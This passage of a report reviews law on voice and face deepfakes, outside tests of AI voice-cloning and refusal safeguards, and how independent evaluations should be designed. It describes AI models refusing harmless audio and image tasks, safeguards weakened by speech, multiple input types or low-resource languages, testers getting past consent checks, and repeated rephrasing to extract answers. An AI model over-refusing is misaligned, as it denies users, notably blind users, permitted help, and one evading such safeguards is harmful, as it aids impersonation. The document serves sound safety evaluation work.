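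In the United States, the Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The law covers pictures and videos, but not a sexual audio recording in a cloned voice. It also applies only once someone publishes an image, whereas a model's refusal stops the image from being made.

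Illinois requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a voiceprint or a scan of facial geometry. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. A platform that searches every upload for a face has the same problem with bystanders that Be My Eyes had, because it may have to measure the faces of people who never enrolled.

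**Marking in the EU.** The AI Act requires developers to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form machines can detect. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that the Act does not name a method or set a minimum detection rate. The EU gave systems on the market before August 2026 until December 2 to comply. OpenAI added SynthID to its audio on July 31, two days before the duty first took effect. It began extending its marking to text in October, citing the Act.

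The duty covers the developers of the systems people use most, but it does little to stop criminals, who can use software that doesn't comply. Professional users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one, though the requirements are lighter for obvious satire and art.

**Emotions and traits in the EU.** The AI Act bans inferring emotions from voices or faces at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking whether its employees sound angry, but not whether its customers do. The Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, politics, union membership, religion or sexual orientation. This second ban overlaps with OpenAI's refusals to judge a speaker's religion or politics, but it does not cover age or accent. It is less clear how it applies to a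 general assistant that tells a blind user what ethnicity a friend appears to be.

**Intimate images in the EU.** The newest ban, which followed the Grok scandal, covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Because the ban is part of the AI Act, it can apply before anyone publishes an image, unlike the US law. The Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so punishing someone who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo is left to national criminal law.

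### Should everyone own their voice?

US federal law gives people no right in their own voice, so they rely on state laws, contracts and sometimes trademarks. In June 2026 the singer Lionel Richie applied to register four clips of his voice as trademarks, including "Hello, is it me you're looking for?", according to Mondaq's *Proposed Federal Act Would Protect Individuals Against AI-Generated Fakes*. He has to show that customers use the clips to identify who is selling something and don't just hear them as famous lyrics, which hardly any private person could do with their own voice.

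The NO FAKES Act would give everyone, famous or not, the right to control realistic AI copies of their voice and appearance. They could license this right but not sell it during their lifetime, and it could last up to 70 years after death. According to Mondaq's *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*, a person could demand, without first going to court, that a platform remove a copy. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on June 18, 2026. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

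The best argument for the right is that it protects people when consent checks and watermarks fail. A teacher whose pupils clone her voice could use it to have the clip taken down without knowing which software they used or proving that she lost money. Fraud laws help only if someone tried to deceive people for gain, and defamation law requires her to show that the clip damaged her reputation.

The bill is less certain to settle a case like Scarlett Johansson's, which its supporters cite. It defines a copy as a realistic, computer-generated voice that is "readily identifiable" as that of someone who did not perform. Many listeners identified Sky as Johansson, but the voice belonged to another actress, and the definition does not make clear whether resemblance alone would be enough.

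Critics also fear the bill will suppress parody, memes and political commentary. Three Republican senators raised free speech concerns in committee, and Ted Cruz wanted protection for political satire, according to Radio Ink's *Senate Panel Advances NO FAKES Act to Protect On-Air Voices* (2026). The bill already exempts news, criticism and parody, but platforms have to decide quickly whether a clip is parody. Deleting it is much safer, because a platform could owe up to $750,000 per work if it wrongly leaves one up.

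The person who posted a removed clip can object, and the platform must restore it if nobody sues within 14 days. That is soon enough for a comedy song, but if a platform removed a satire of a candidate ten days before an election, the clip would come back after the vote. Faster review of political clips would help, though it would also put some convincing fakes back online sooner.

Enforcement is also uncertain. A platform cannot tell from the sound whether a singer licensed a copy of her voice, and a lawsuit is useless against a scammer nobody can find. Music Times' *U.S. Revives 'No Fakes Act' as AI Voice and Face Cloning Expands* (2026) reports that small companies and open-source developers worry about the cost of compliance. YouTube supports the bill and already has much of the software it would need to comply. A small video site would have to build that software, buy it or remove almost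 everything people complain about.

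## 2024 to 2026: What outside tests have found

Most published figures on these safeguards come from the companies that built them. Consumer groups and university researchers have also run tests, usually by signing up as customers or sending questions to a model through its public interface.

### Consent checks on voice cloning

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published a review of six voice-cloning services. Brookman (2025) described the method to a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman*. The testers chose free or cheap services with a range of safeguards and tried to clone a colleague's voice on each one from publicly available recordings. The table combines his account with the prices and further results that NBC Miami reported.

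| Service | Proof of consent | Result | Price of a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | A ticked box | Cloned easily | $5 |
| Speechify | A ticked box | Cloned easily | Free |
| PlayHT | A ticked box | Cloned easily | Free |
| Lovo | A ticked box | Cloned easily | Free |
| Resemble AI | A set phrase, recorded live | Check easily bypassed | $1 |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Check somewhat effective | Free |

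In its announcement, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports criticised four companies for failing to take basic steps. NBC Miami counted five with weak safeguards because it included Resemble AI, which had a real check that the testers got past. A Resemble AI spokesperson replied that the company had "implemented robust safeguards" against impersonation, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

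The testers used one colleague's voice, so the review cannot be used to estimate how often the checks at Resemble AI and Descript fail. One voice is enough to show that the other four services lack a real check, because they rely on a tick box, which cannot detect whose voice is in a recording. The group picked the six services for their variety, so the result does not show that two-thirds of the market lacks a real check.

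Descript's consent statement is the closest of the six to the consent phrase that OpenAI now requires for custom voices, so Descript's better result is mildly encouraging for OpenAI. Resemble AI's failure is a concern for ElevenLabs, whose Voice CAPTCHA also relies on a live reading, although its script changes each time. The testers did not encounter this check at ElevenLabs in 2025, so either the company has extended it since then or it covers only some of the cloning products.

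Consumer Reports recommended consent checks, watermarks and a block on the voices of influential people. It also wanted companies to collect customers' credit card details and to stop their tools from reading out phrases common in scams. More than 75,000 people later urged the Federal Trade Commission to act, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, describes tests of free and paid Speechify accounts sixteen months after the review. The service had a script-reading step by then, but the students wrote that it was easy to evade. They cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They also had Speechify's voices read out several well-known scam messages, and the service did not stop them. The students were making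 a case to regulators against the company, but they and Consumer Reports independently reached the same conclusion about its consent check.

According to the complaint, Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025. The share that involved cloned voices is unknown, and NBC Miami noted that there is little research on it.

### When a refusal looks like an inability

The broadest outside test of GPT-4o's audio understanding came from National Taiwan University. In *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran an October 2024 version of the model on Dynamic-SUPERB, a collection of 180 tasks involving speech, music and other sounds. They wanted to measure its abilities, but on some tasks it gave almost no correct answers because it kept apologising and declining, so they began to count refusals as well.

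Much of what outside testers found agrees with OpenAI's system card. GPT-4o refused nearly every request to judge a speaker's age or gender. It did answer questions about accents, which OpenAI's rules allow, and did better on them than most of the other models.

The refusals were less consistent than OpenAI's 98% figure for speaker identification might suggest. In two of the tasks, GPT-4o had to judge whether the same person was speaking in two clips, and it tended to refuse one task and answer the other. Lin and colleagues suspect that the wording of the instructions caused the difference, though recording quality may also have contributed. If they are right about the wording, a refusal rate from one set of questions does not reliably predict how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

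GPT-4o also refused many harmless requests, such as counting the speakers in a clip, marking the beats in a piece of music or telling a major chord from a minor one. It declined almost every request to detect fake audio, and scored 1.57%, 0% and 0% on three such tasks where random guessing would score 50%. These refusals leave someone who wants to check whether a voicemail is genuine without an answer, but the models that did answer also scored below 50%, so relying on them would have been worse.

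These refusals were concentrated in particular tasks. On a separate set of 10,000 questions about sounds, music and speech, GPT-4o refused only about 1%.

A model might say "Sorry, I can't do that" for at least three reasons: it is following a privacy rule, it has learned not to guess when unsure, or it lacks the ability. An outsider can't tell which from the reply alone. Lin and colleagues looked for clues by comparing similar tasks. GPT-4o refused about 90% of questions that asked it to choose how far a speaker was from the microphone, but it was much more willing to estimate a distance in its own words, such as "1.5 to 2 meters". Privacy cannot explain that difference, so the model was probably avoiding a precise answer it could not give reliably.

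Counting refusals is error-prone. Lin and colleagues did it in two ways, by searching for words such as "sorry" and by having a small language model classify each reply. The model misclassified some correct transcriptions as refusals. The word search missed cases in which GPT-4o was asked to sing and wrote out the lyrics instead.

*SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a set of speech tests for South-East Asian languages, offers better evidence that GPT-4o can recognise speakers but refuses to. The model refused 89.5% of the speaker-recognition questions and answered the rest correctly. Even if each question had only two options, guessing would produce 20 correct answers in a row only about once in a million tries. The figures are approximate, because the paper also reports an overall accuracy of 14.49%, which is higher than the 10.5% of questions answered. The model may also have answered only the easiest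 questions. Still, the result fits Kuzmin and colleagues' finding that a model can retain a speaker's identity internally.

Why a model refuses a request matters for safety. If it refuses because it lacks the ability, the refusal disappears when the model improves, while a trained refusal may remain.

### The same request as text, speech or image

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers can run on many models. Several recent benchmarks give a model the same request in different forms to check whether refusals learned in text carry over to the other forms.

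*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented each request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds, in English and Chinese. The models tested refused plainly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, which matches what OpenAI had reported for GPT-4o. When requests were spoken, however, the models were less reliable at keeping secrets such as account numbers and showed more bias.

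Simple tests of this kind are becoming too easy to separate good models from very good ones. *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026), a developer's report on an open full-duplex model, states that the model refused 100% of 520 harmful instructions read aloud by a synthetic voice. The test included no harmless requests, so it did not measure over-refusal.

Wang and colleagues found much larger failures when the words were harmless and only the sound revealed a risk. For example, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, or someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away. Models often answered as if nothing were unusual. To find out why, the researchers ran three checks:

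1. They confirmed that each transcript was harmless when read on its own.
2. They wrote the missing information into the transcript, for instance "the speaker is a child". Strong text models then responded appropriately.
3. They asked the speech models directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. The leading models usually knew.

The models therefore had the information and were able to respond to it appropriately, but did not do so, even though every test began with a reminder that the speaker's voice and surroundings might matter. Ordinary users give no such reminder, so the failures are probably more common in everyday use.

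A perfect score on this part of the test is a less obvious goal for a developer. The benchmark requires a model to adapt to a child's voice but also to refuse requests to profile a speaker. A model can do both by adjusting its answer without commenting on the speaker, but it would sometimes mistake an adult with a high voice for a child. It may also be hard to train a model to ignore a speaker's traits in one situation and act on them in another.

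*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, covers safety, fairness and privacy and includes real recordings. According to Wang and colleagues, it tests only audio and does not keep the words fixed while changing one feature of the sound. It therefore cannot show whether a model fails because of the words or the voice.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) did find that speech weakens safeguards. For *RedVox*, they had volunteers read harmful statements aloud, each followed by a short written question. For comparison, they wrote out the whole request and attached a clip of silence or background noise. Models gave more harmful responses when the harmful part was spoken. This does not necessarily contradict VoxSafeBench, because about a third of the requests in RedVox involve stereotypes, and Wang and colleagues also found that fairness suffered in speech. Splitting a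 request between speech and writing may also confuse a model in a way that an ordinary spoken question would not.

Whether audio or text prompts lead to more toxic responses can depend on the model. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared two open models and found that Phi-4 tended to give more toxic responses to audio and Qwen2 to text, though the differences were modest. Both models refused requests about privacy violations more often than many other kinds of request. By contrast, *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a study of assistants that see and hear from the wearer's point of view, found that most models did worse than their own average on privacy and psychological harm, and better on physical and financial harm. The tests used different questions, so it remains unclear whether privacy is a particular weakness, and an overall refusal rate would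 not show such a weakness.

Images have less predictable effects. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that adding an image to an otherwise identical request affected the refusal rate, as did irrelevant properties of the image. Each condition used 100 prompts, so a measured rate of 50% could be off by about ten percentage points in either direction. The researchers counted empty replies as refusals, which makes sense if a filter blocked the answer, but this would also include technical faults.

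*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested eight image conditions, including blank pictures, harmful pictures and pictures of written text. For directly harmful requests, no condition was consistently safer or riskier across the models. But most models refused fewer than 5% of harmless requests sent as plain text, and 10% to 60% of them when the words appeared in an image. Blind people send this kind of input when they photograph a letter or a label, so this over-refusal could fall hardest on the people who rely most on image understanding.

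Combining text, images and speech may weaken refusals further. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) describes a case in which an open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, refused a request in text, gave a hedged but safe answer when an image was added, and complied when speech was added too. One case cannot show how common this is, but it shows that a product that accepts all three may comply with a request its model refuses in text.

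### Languages and accents

Savoldi and colleagues reviewed the documents that came with 38 speech models and found that only 11 reported any safety evaluation and specified the languages. Three of the 38, or 8%, reported one beyond English. The researchers then used RedVox to test eight models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish:

| Type of response, all models | English | Other four languages |
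|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5.1% | 10.0% |
| Borderline | 10.3% | 13.0% |

Unsafe responses were almost twice as common in other languages as in English. Open models accounted for most of the gap. Voxtral, which had the largest gap among them, gave unsafe responses to as many as 28% of requests in French and Spanish, about 15 percentage points more than in English.

The newer commercial models did much better. GPT-realtime-2, an OpenAI speech model, and two versions of Google's Gemini 3.1 each gave unsafe responses to at most 3.1% of requests across all five languages. Qwen3-Omni, an open model, had a rate of 3.4%, so openness alone does not explain Voxtral's result.

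GPT-realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its responses were "safe by accident", meaning the model misunderstood the request and harmlessly answered a different one. A test that counted only harmful replies would have scored these responses as safe. A later version that understands speech better could lose some of this safety.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI text model, graded the responses, including those from OpenAI's own speech model. The researchers checked its grades against human labels for 250 responses. It scored 0.79 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and recall, at classifying responses as safe, borderline or unsafe. That is accurate enough to show that Voxtral did far worse than GPT-realtime-2, but not to rank models whose rates differ by a few tenths of a point.

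All five languages in RedVox have plenty of training data, so the gap is probably larger in languages with less. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) tested written requests in 23 languages. On average, models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with a lot of training data, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in those with little. Even in the last group, the researchers could usually tell harmful requests from harmless ones by examining the models' internal numbers. This suggests that the models represent the harm internally but have not learned to refuse in those languages. Spoken requests in these languages may expose the same weakness, with speech recognition errors adding to it.

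Accents are harder to study because speakers also differ in other ways. To limit this problem, VoxSafeBench gives two imaginary candidates identical scripts and changes one feature, such as accent, gender or age, while keeping the others as similar as possible. A fair model should prefer neither candidate. Models were less fair when they had to hear the difference than when the text stated it. This is evidence that a voice can affect how a model treats someone, but not that an accent makes it refuse more or less often. OpenAI found no such effect on refusals when it tested GPT-4o with 27 synthetic voices. RedVox includes English recordings by non-native speakers, but too few of them to separate the effect of an accent from that of an individual voice.

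### Limits the tests share

Outside tests tend to cover products already out of date. Lin and colleagues tested a model from October 2024, and *SEA-SpeechBench* still included GPT-4o in September 2026, two months after OpenAI began replacing it in ChatGPT's voice mode. RedVox tested recent models, but it came out in June 2026, a month before GPT-Live. The GPT-4o results are therefore weak evidence about the voice that most ChatGPT users now hear.

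The samples of real people are also small. Consumer Reports used one voice. The public version of RedVox has 26, because only half of its 52 volunteers, all researchers, agreed to let others use their recordings. In a questionnaire, participants said they worried about strangers recognising their voices and linking them to hateful or criminal statements. Synthetic voices avoid this problem. VoxSafeBench mostly uses them, and a check found that its main results also held for human recordings. But synthetic speech is unrealistically clear, as it was in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o.

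Most of the researchers worked through public interfaces, so they could not tell which safeguard caused a refusal. The version of GPT-4o that Lin and colleagues tested may have lacked protections that OpenAI added to ChatGPT, such as the voice classifier.

Few of the tests resemble the way people use voice assistants. Most are short exchanges with prepared questions, so they show little about emotional reliance. OpenAI thought background noise might weaken GPT-4o's refusals, but RedVox includes noise only alongside written requests. VoxSafeBench mixes noise with speech and found refusals about as common as in text, but its speakers were mostly synthetic and did not interrupt the model or speak over a bad phone line.

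## What an independent evaluation would need

Most outside testers have used these products as ordinary customers, so they could not see which layer had stopped a request. Few ran enough trials to check a developer's figures. An independent evaluation, in which a party that the developer does not control runs the tests and can publish the results, could identify the layer and run enough trials. It would mainly need volunteers, accounts that the developer will not close, and a way to switch the classifiers off. It would not need the model's source code or training data.

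### A claim that a test can refute

OpenAI wrote in 2024 that the remaining risk of ChatGPT speaking in an unapproved voice was "minimal". No test could disprove this, because OpenAI did not say how many failures would be too many. A testable claim might be: "If an attacker has a 30-second recording of someone, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 will make ChatGPT speak in that person's voice for more than two seconds." This specifies the product, the attacker's resources, the kind of failure and the acceptable rate.

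The evaluator and the developer should also agree in advance how to judge whether two voices match. Otherwise, the developer could dismiss an embarrassing clip as too minor to count. Speaker verification software is consistent, but it may miss an imitation that would fool a relative, so a panel of listeners should judge the close cases. For photographs, the claim has to be clear about whether reading a name off a badge counts as naming a person.

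### The product and the model underneath

The evaluator should send the same requests to the finished product and to the model with its classifiers switched off. The first test shows how the product responds to the public, and comparing the two shows how much the product relies on its classifiers. That reliance matters if the developer also sells the model without them.

Separate scores for two layers do not predict how well they work together. Suppose a model imitates a voice in 2% of attempts and the classifier misses 2% of imitations. If the failures are unrelated, an imitation gets through in 0.04% of attempts (0.02 × 0.02). But if background noise causes errors in both the model and the classifier, most imitations may occur in the clips that the classifier handles badly, and the rate could approach 2%.

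OpenAI has made part of this comparison itself. Its red teamers first tested a version of GPT-Live with no safety training, then tested the model in two more rounds as the training improved. OpenAI did not publish failure rates for any round. Customers cannot work them out either, because they see only the refusal, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024).

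Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results may reveal little about a model outside the test settings. Testers of a voice product should therefore use it on cheap phones and in moving cars, as customers do, as well as send it clean audio files.

### Real voices and faces, used with consent

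Real recordings can include emotion, background noise and overlapping talk, which OpenAI acknowledged its synthetic speech might miss. But speakers have to agree to how testers will use their recordings, and consent to a speech recognition study does not cover an attempt to clone their voices.

When OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify people from photos, it used its own employees to represent less public people. But a refusal to name someone shows little if the model could not have recognised them. A good test therefore needs people who are not famous but whom the model could recognise, such as local councillors or minor actors. The evaluator can check whether the model recognises them by showing their photos to a version without refusal training.

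Volunteers can also help test consent checks. With permission, a volunteer could try to get past OpenAI's check by using a sibling's voice, or by cloning the consent phrase with another company's product. To test a list of blocked voices, such as ElevenLabs' No Go Voices, the company could add 50 volunteers' voices to the list and let the evaluator try to clone them, so that no politician would have to take part.

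The evaluator should keep the recordings private and publish only the scores, because many volunteers, like half of those in RedVox, will not want to share their recordings. A different evaluator could then check the results under the same consent terms.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no misses can look more convincing than it is. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out a miss rate if it would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a threshold of *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

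With 300 trials and a miss rate of 1%, the chance of a clean result is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. A perfect score in 300 trials is therefore still compatible with a true miss rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes ten times as many:

| Trials without a miss | Highest miss rate that the result still allows |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
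| 30,000 | About 0.01% |

If one miss occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the evaluator needs about 4,700 trials to support the claim of one in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, but clips of the same person tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 100 volunteers each provide 30 clips, and the results for one person's clips have a correlation of 0.1. The 3,000 clips provide about as much information as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1) = 769 independent ones, so even if the test finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. Recruiting more people lowers this limit more than recording more clips of each person.

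At OpenAI's listed price of five cents a minute for GPT-Live-1, 3,000 two-minute conversations would cost $300, plus text model charges. Finding and paying several hundred volunteers would cost far more, though still very little for a large developer.

### False alarms at every threshold

OpenAI did not publish the size of the test, or the mix of clips, behind the 0.96 precision of GPT-4o's voice classifier. Imagine a test with 100 deviations and 500 normal conversations. A classifier that catches all 100 deviations and raises four false alarms has a precision of 100 ÷ 104, or 0.96. Now suppose that in everyday use only one conversation in 10,000 contains a deviation:

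| | Hypothetical test | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 | 10,000 |
| Real deviations, all caught | 100 | 1 |
| Normal conversations wrongly cut off | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 80 of 9,999 (0.8%) |
| Precision | 96% | About 1% |

The classifier works equally well in both columns, but precision falls from 96% to about 1% because real deviations are much rarer in everyday use. If the test had 5,000 normal conversations instead of 500, four false alarms would mean a false-alarm rate of 0.08%, and precision in everyday use would be about 11%. The published precision of 0.96 is consistent with either test size. An evaluator should therefore publish the false-alarm rate, which does not depend on how many deviations the test contains.

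Even this rate describes the classifier at only one threshold. The evaluator should ask for the classifier's score on each clip and plot the miss rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Readers could then see whether the classifier separates the clips well or just flags many of them, and how many users' clips a different threshold would wrongly flag.

A trained refusal has no such threshold, so the evaluator has to measure over-refusal with separate harmless requests. These work best when each is paired with a similar request that the model should refuse. For example, a request to read the name on a conference badge could be paired with a request to name a stranger from their face, and a question about a speaker's accent with one about their intelligence. Blind users, who may lose most from over-refusal, should help write the harmless requests.

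### Results for each language, accent and skin tone

An average can hide poor performance for one group. If a classifier catches every deviation in 19 languages but misses 20% of them in a twentieth, its average miss rate across the 20 languages is 1%. OpenAI's single figure for languages other than English could hide such a gap.

Reporting results separately for each language requires a much larger sample. If 3,000 trials are spread over 20 languages, each language gets 150, and the true miss rate in a language with a perfect score could still be as high as 2%. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 in every language would take 60,000 trials. A more realistic plan is to run a small test in many languages, look for large gaps, and then thoroughly test the few languages with the worst results. Accent tests should have different people read the same script under the same recording conditions,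 with many speakers for each accent so that one unusual voice doesn't decide the result.

OpenAI found that GPT-4V recognised traits about equally well across groups. That does not show whether the model refuses to name faces equally often across groups, or whether it gives some groups the wrong name more often. Skin tone also varies within a racial group and affects how clearly a camera captures a face in poor light. An evaluator should measure skin tone directly and report correct names, wrong names and refusals separately for each range of tones.

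### Testers who adapt

A fixed list of questions measures how a model treats someone who asks once. OpenAI's published refusal rates for naming strangers in photos in 2023 and identifying speakers in 2024 were both about 98%. If each attempt has an independent 98% chance of refusal, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is 0.98^*n*:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
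| 15 | 26% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 100 | 87% |

About 35 attempts, perhaps half an hour's work, therefore give even odds of getting an answer. But real attempts are not independent. Repeating the same question about the same photo may produce the same refusal every time, while someone who learns from each refusal may succeed on the fifth try. Evaluators should give skilled testers a fixed amount of time and let them change their approach. The published results should include how many testers succeeded within one, 15 and 100 attempts, and how many of the names were right.

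Account monitoring can lower these odds. If the developer closes an account after ten suspicious requests, the chance of an answer falls to 18% per account under the same assumptions. The evaluator should therefore test once with monitoring on and once with it off, and report how easy it is to open a new account.

### Repetition after each update

Results go out of date quickly because a model can change while its name and card stay the same. OpenAI noted in the GPT-Live card that it compared the new models with the latest versions of the old ones, whose scores may differ slightly from those at launch. It updated GPT-Live itself three months after release.

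Repeating the test requires a fixed set of requests, part of which the evaluator keeps secret so the developer cannot train on it. Continued access to the old version, which Longpre and colleagues list among researchers' needs, also helps because evaluators can then run both versions with the same equipment and judges. Small changes take many requests to detect, about 1,100 for each version for an 80% chance of noticing that a failure rate has risen from 2% to 4%.

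### What stands in the way

The most immediate obstacle is the developers' terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that, as of March 2024, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited many of the methods that safety researchers use, such as getting around a model's refusals. The companies could close a researcher's account or sue. Longpre and colleagues also reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its system plagiarised images.

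Voice research is especially likely to cause such suspensions because a researcher who makes 3,000 attempts to clone volunteers' voices looks like a fraudster to an automatic monitor. Some researchers avoid the risk by studying models such as Meta's Llama, which they can download and run themselves. But a downloaded model does not include the classifiers and account monitoring of a commercial product, so these tests leave out several of the safeguards that most need checking.

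Biometric privacy law is another obstacle. The embeddings that speaker verification software computes may well count as voiceprints, for which Illinois requires written consent. A company that negligently collected them from 100 people without consent could owe $100,000. Volunteers can sign a consent form, but celebrities and passers-by recorded in the background usually will not. Evaluators could avoid most of the problem by using volunteers in place of celebrities and recording background noise without strangers' voices.

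Developers also keep much about their classifiers secret. Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker who could see a classifier's scores could adjust a clip until it just passed. The developer can instead show the scores to the evaluator in confidence and let the evaluator publish the error rates, from which an attacker would learn very little.

### Legal protection for outside testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments, which they call safe harbors. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. The risk of such claims is real, since OpenAI argued in its dispute with the New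 York Times that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid other people's private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Someone outside the company would need to be able to judge whether they had acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic kept that decision for themselves, which gave researchers little assurance.

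The technical safe harbor protects researchers' accounts. The developer would let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. A university that approved a voice study would be responsible for misuse through the accounts it authorised. Advance approval addresses the developer's main practical difficulty, which is telling a researcher from a criminal who claims to be one. It would work less well if the developer chose only friendly universities.

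A company can waive its own right to sue a tester, but it can't waive the rights of a person whose voice the tester copied without consent. It also can't exempt testers from criminal law. Deliberately getting a photo-editing model to produce sexual images of children can be a crime even in a safety test, and only governments could grant an exemption. Without one, a tester can check whether Grok refuses to undress a consenting adult in a photo, but has to leave the most serious cases to the authorities.

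OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some model safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope was somewhat ambiguous. In a 2025 follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs, and a way to share reports among the companies affected. Sharing reports would be useful for voice generation, because a trick that makes one company's speech model imitate a user may also work on another's.

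### Freedom to publish

An independent evaluator needs the right to publish, because otherwise results unfavorable to the developer may never reach the public. Developers want control over publication for several reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

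Of these reasons, the request for time is the most convincing for voice and image safeguards, because a phrase that makes a model imitate any voice would be useful to criminals within minutes. That justifies withholding the phrase for perhaps 90 days, but not permanently withholding how often it worked. Trade secrets are a weaker reason, because a report on refusals and false alarms doesn't need to describe how the company built or trained the model.

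Anthropic's agreement with METR shows that a developer can accept such terms. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

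OpenAI gave Apollo Research partly similar terms in November. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something only from conversations with employees, it cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, but Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

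An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays it and who controls the choices made in the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for approving the members of several assessment teams and choosing which employees they may interview. Staff interviews matter less in a test of voices than in an investigation of how a company trains its models. In a voice test, it matters more that the developer cannot choose the volunteers, questions or languages.

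### Whether the 2026 arrangements cover voices and faces

Developers and governments set up more outside scrutiny in 2026 than in any earlier year, but almost all of it concerns other dangers:

| Arrangement | What it examines | Does it cover voice and image safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Risk assessments, incidents and safety practices | Not among the announced priorities |
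| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Alignment and safeguards during training and internal use | Not in the first phase |
| Illinois audits | Whether a developer follows its own framework for catastrophic risks | Only if the developer includes them |
| California's proposed registry | Who may audit AI systems | It would not set the subject of an audit |
| EU evaluations | Compliance with the AI Act, and systemic risks | Possibly, if the harm is large enough |

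The embedded evaluators mainly look for signs that a model could escape control or help with a serious attack. SecureBio, for instance, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings during training, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, but none of the five groups' tasks involves testing whether ChatGPT copies a caller's voice.

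OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier outside tests of GPT-5 with the same priorities. They covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. There is a reasonable case for these priorities, since expert evaluators are scarce and a model that attacks other companies' systems can do enormous damage. But testing voices and faces requires speech researchers, speakers of many languages and disabled users, most of whom could not do METR's work. A developer could pay for both kinds of testing without taking many experts away from work on catastrophic risks.

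Critics consider OpenAI's programme too narrow for its purpose. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

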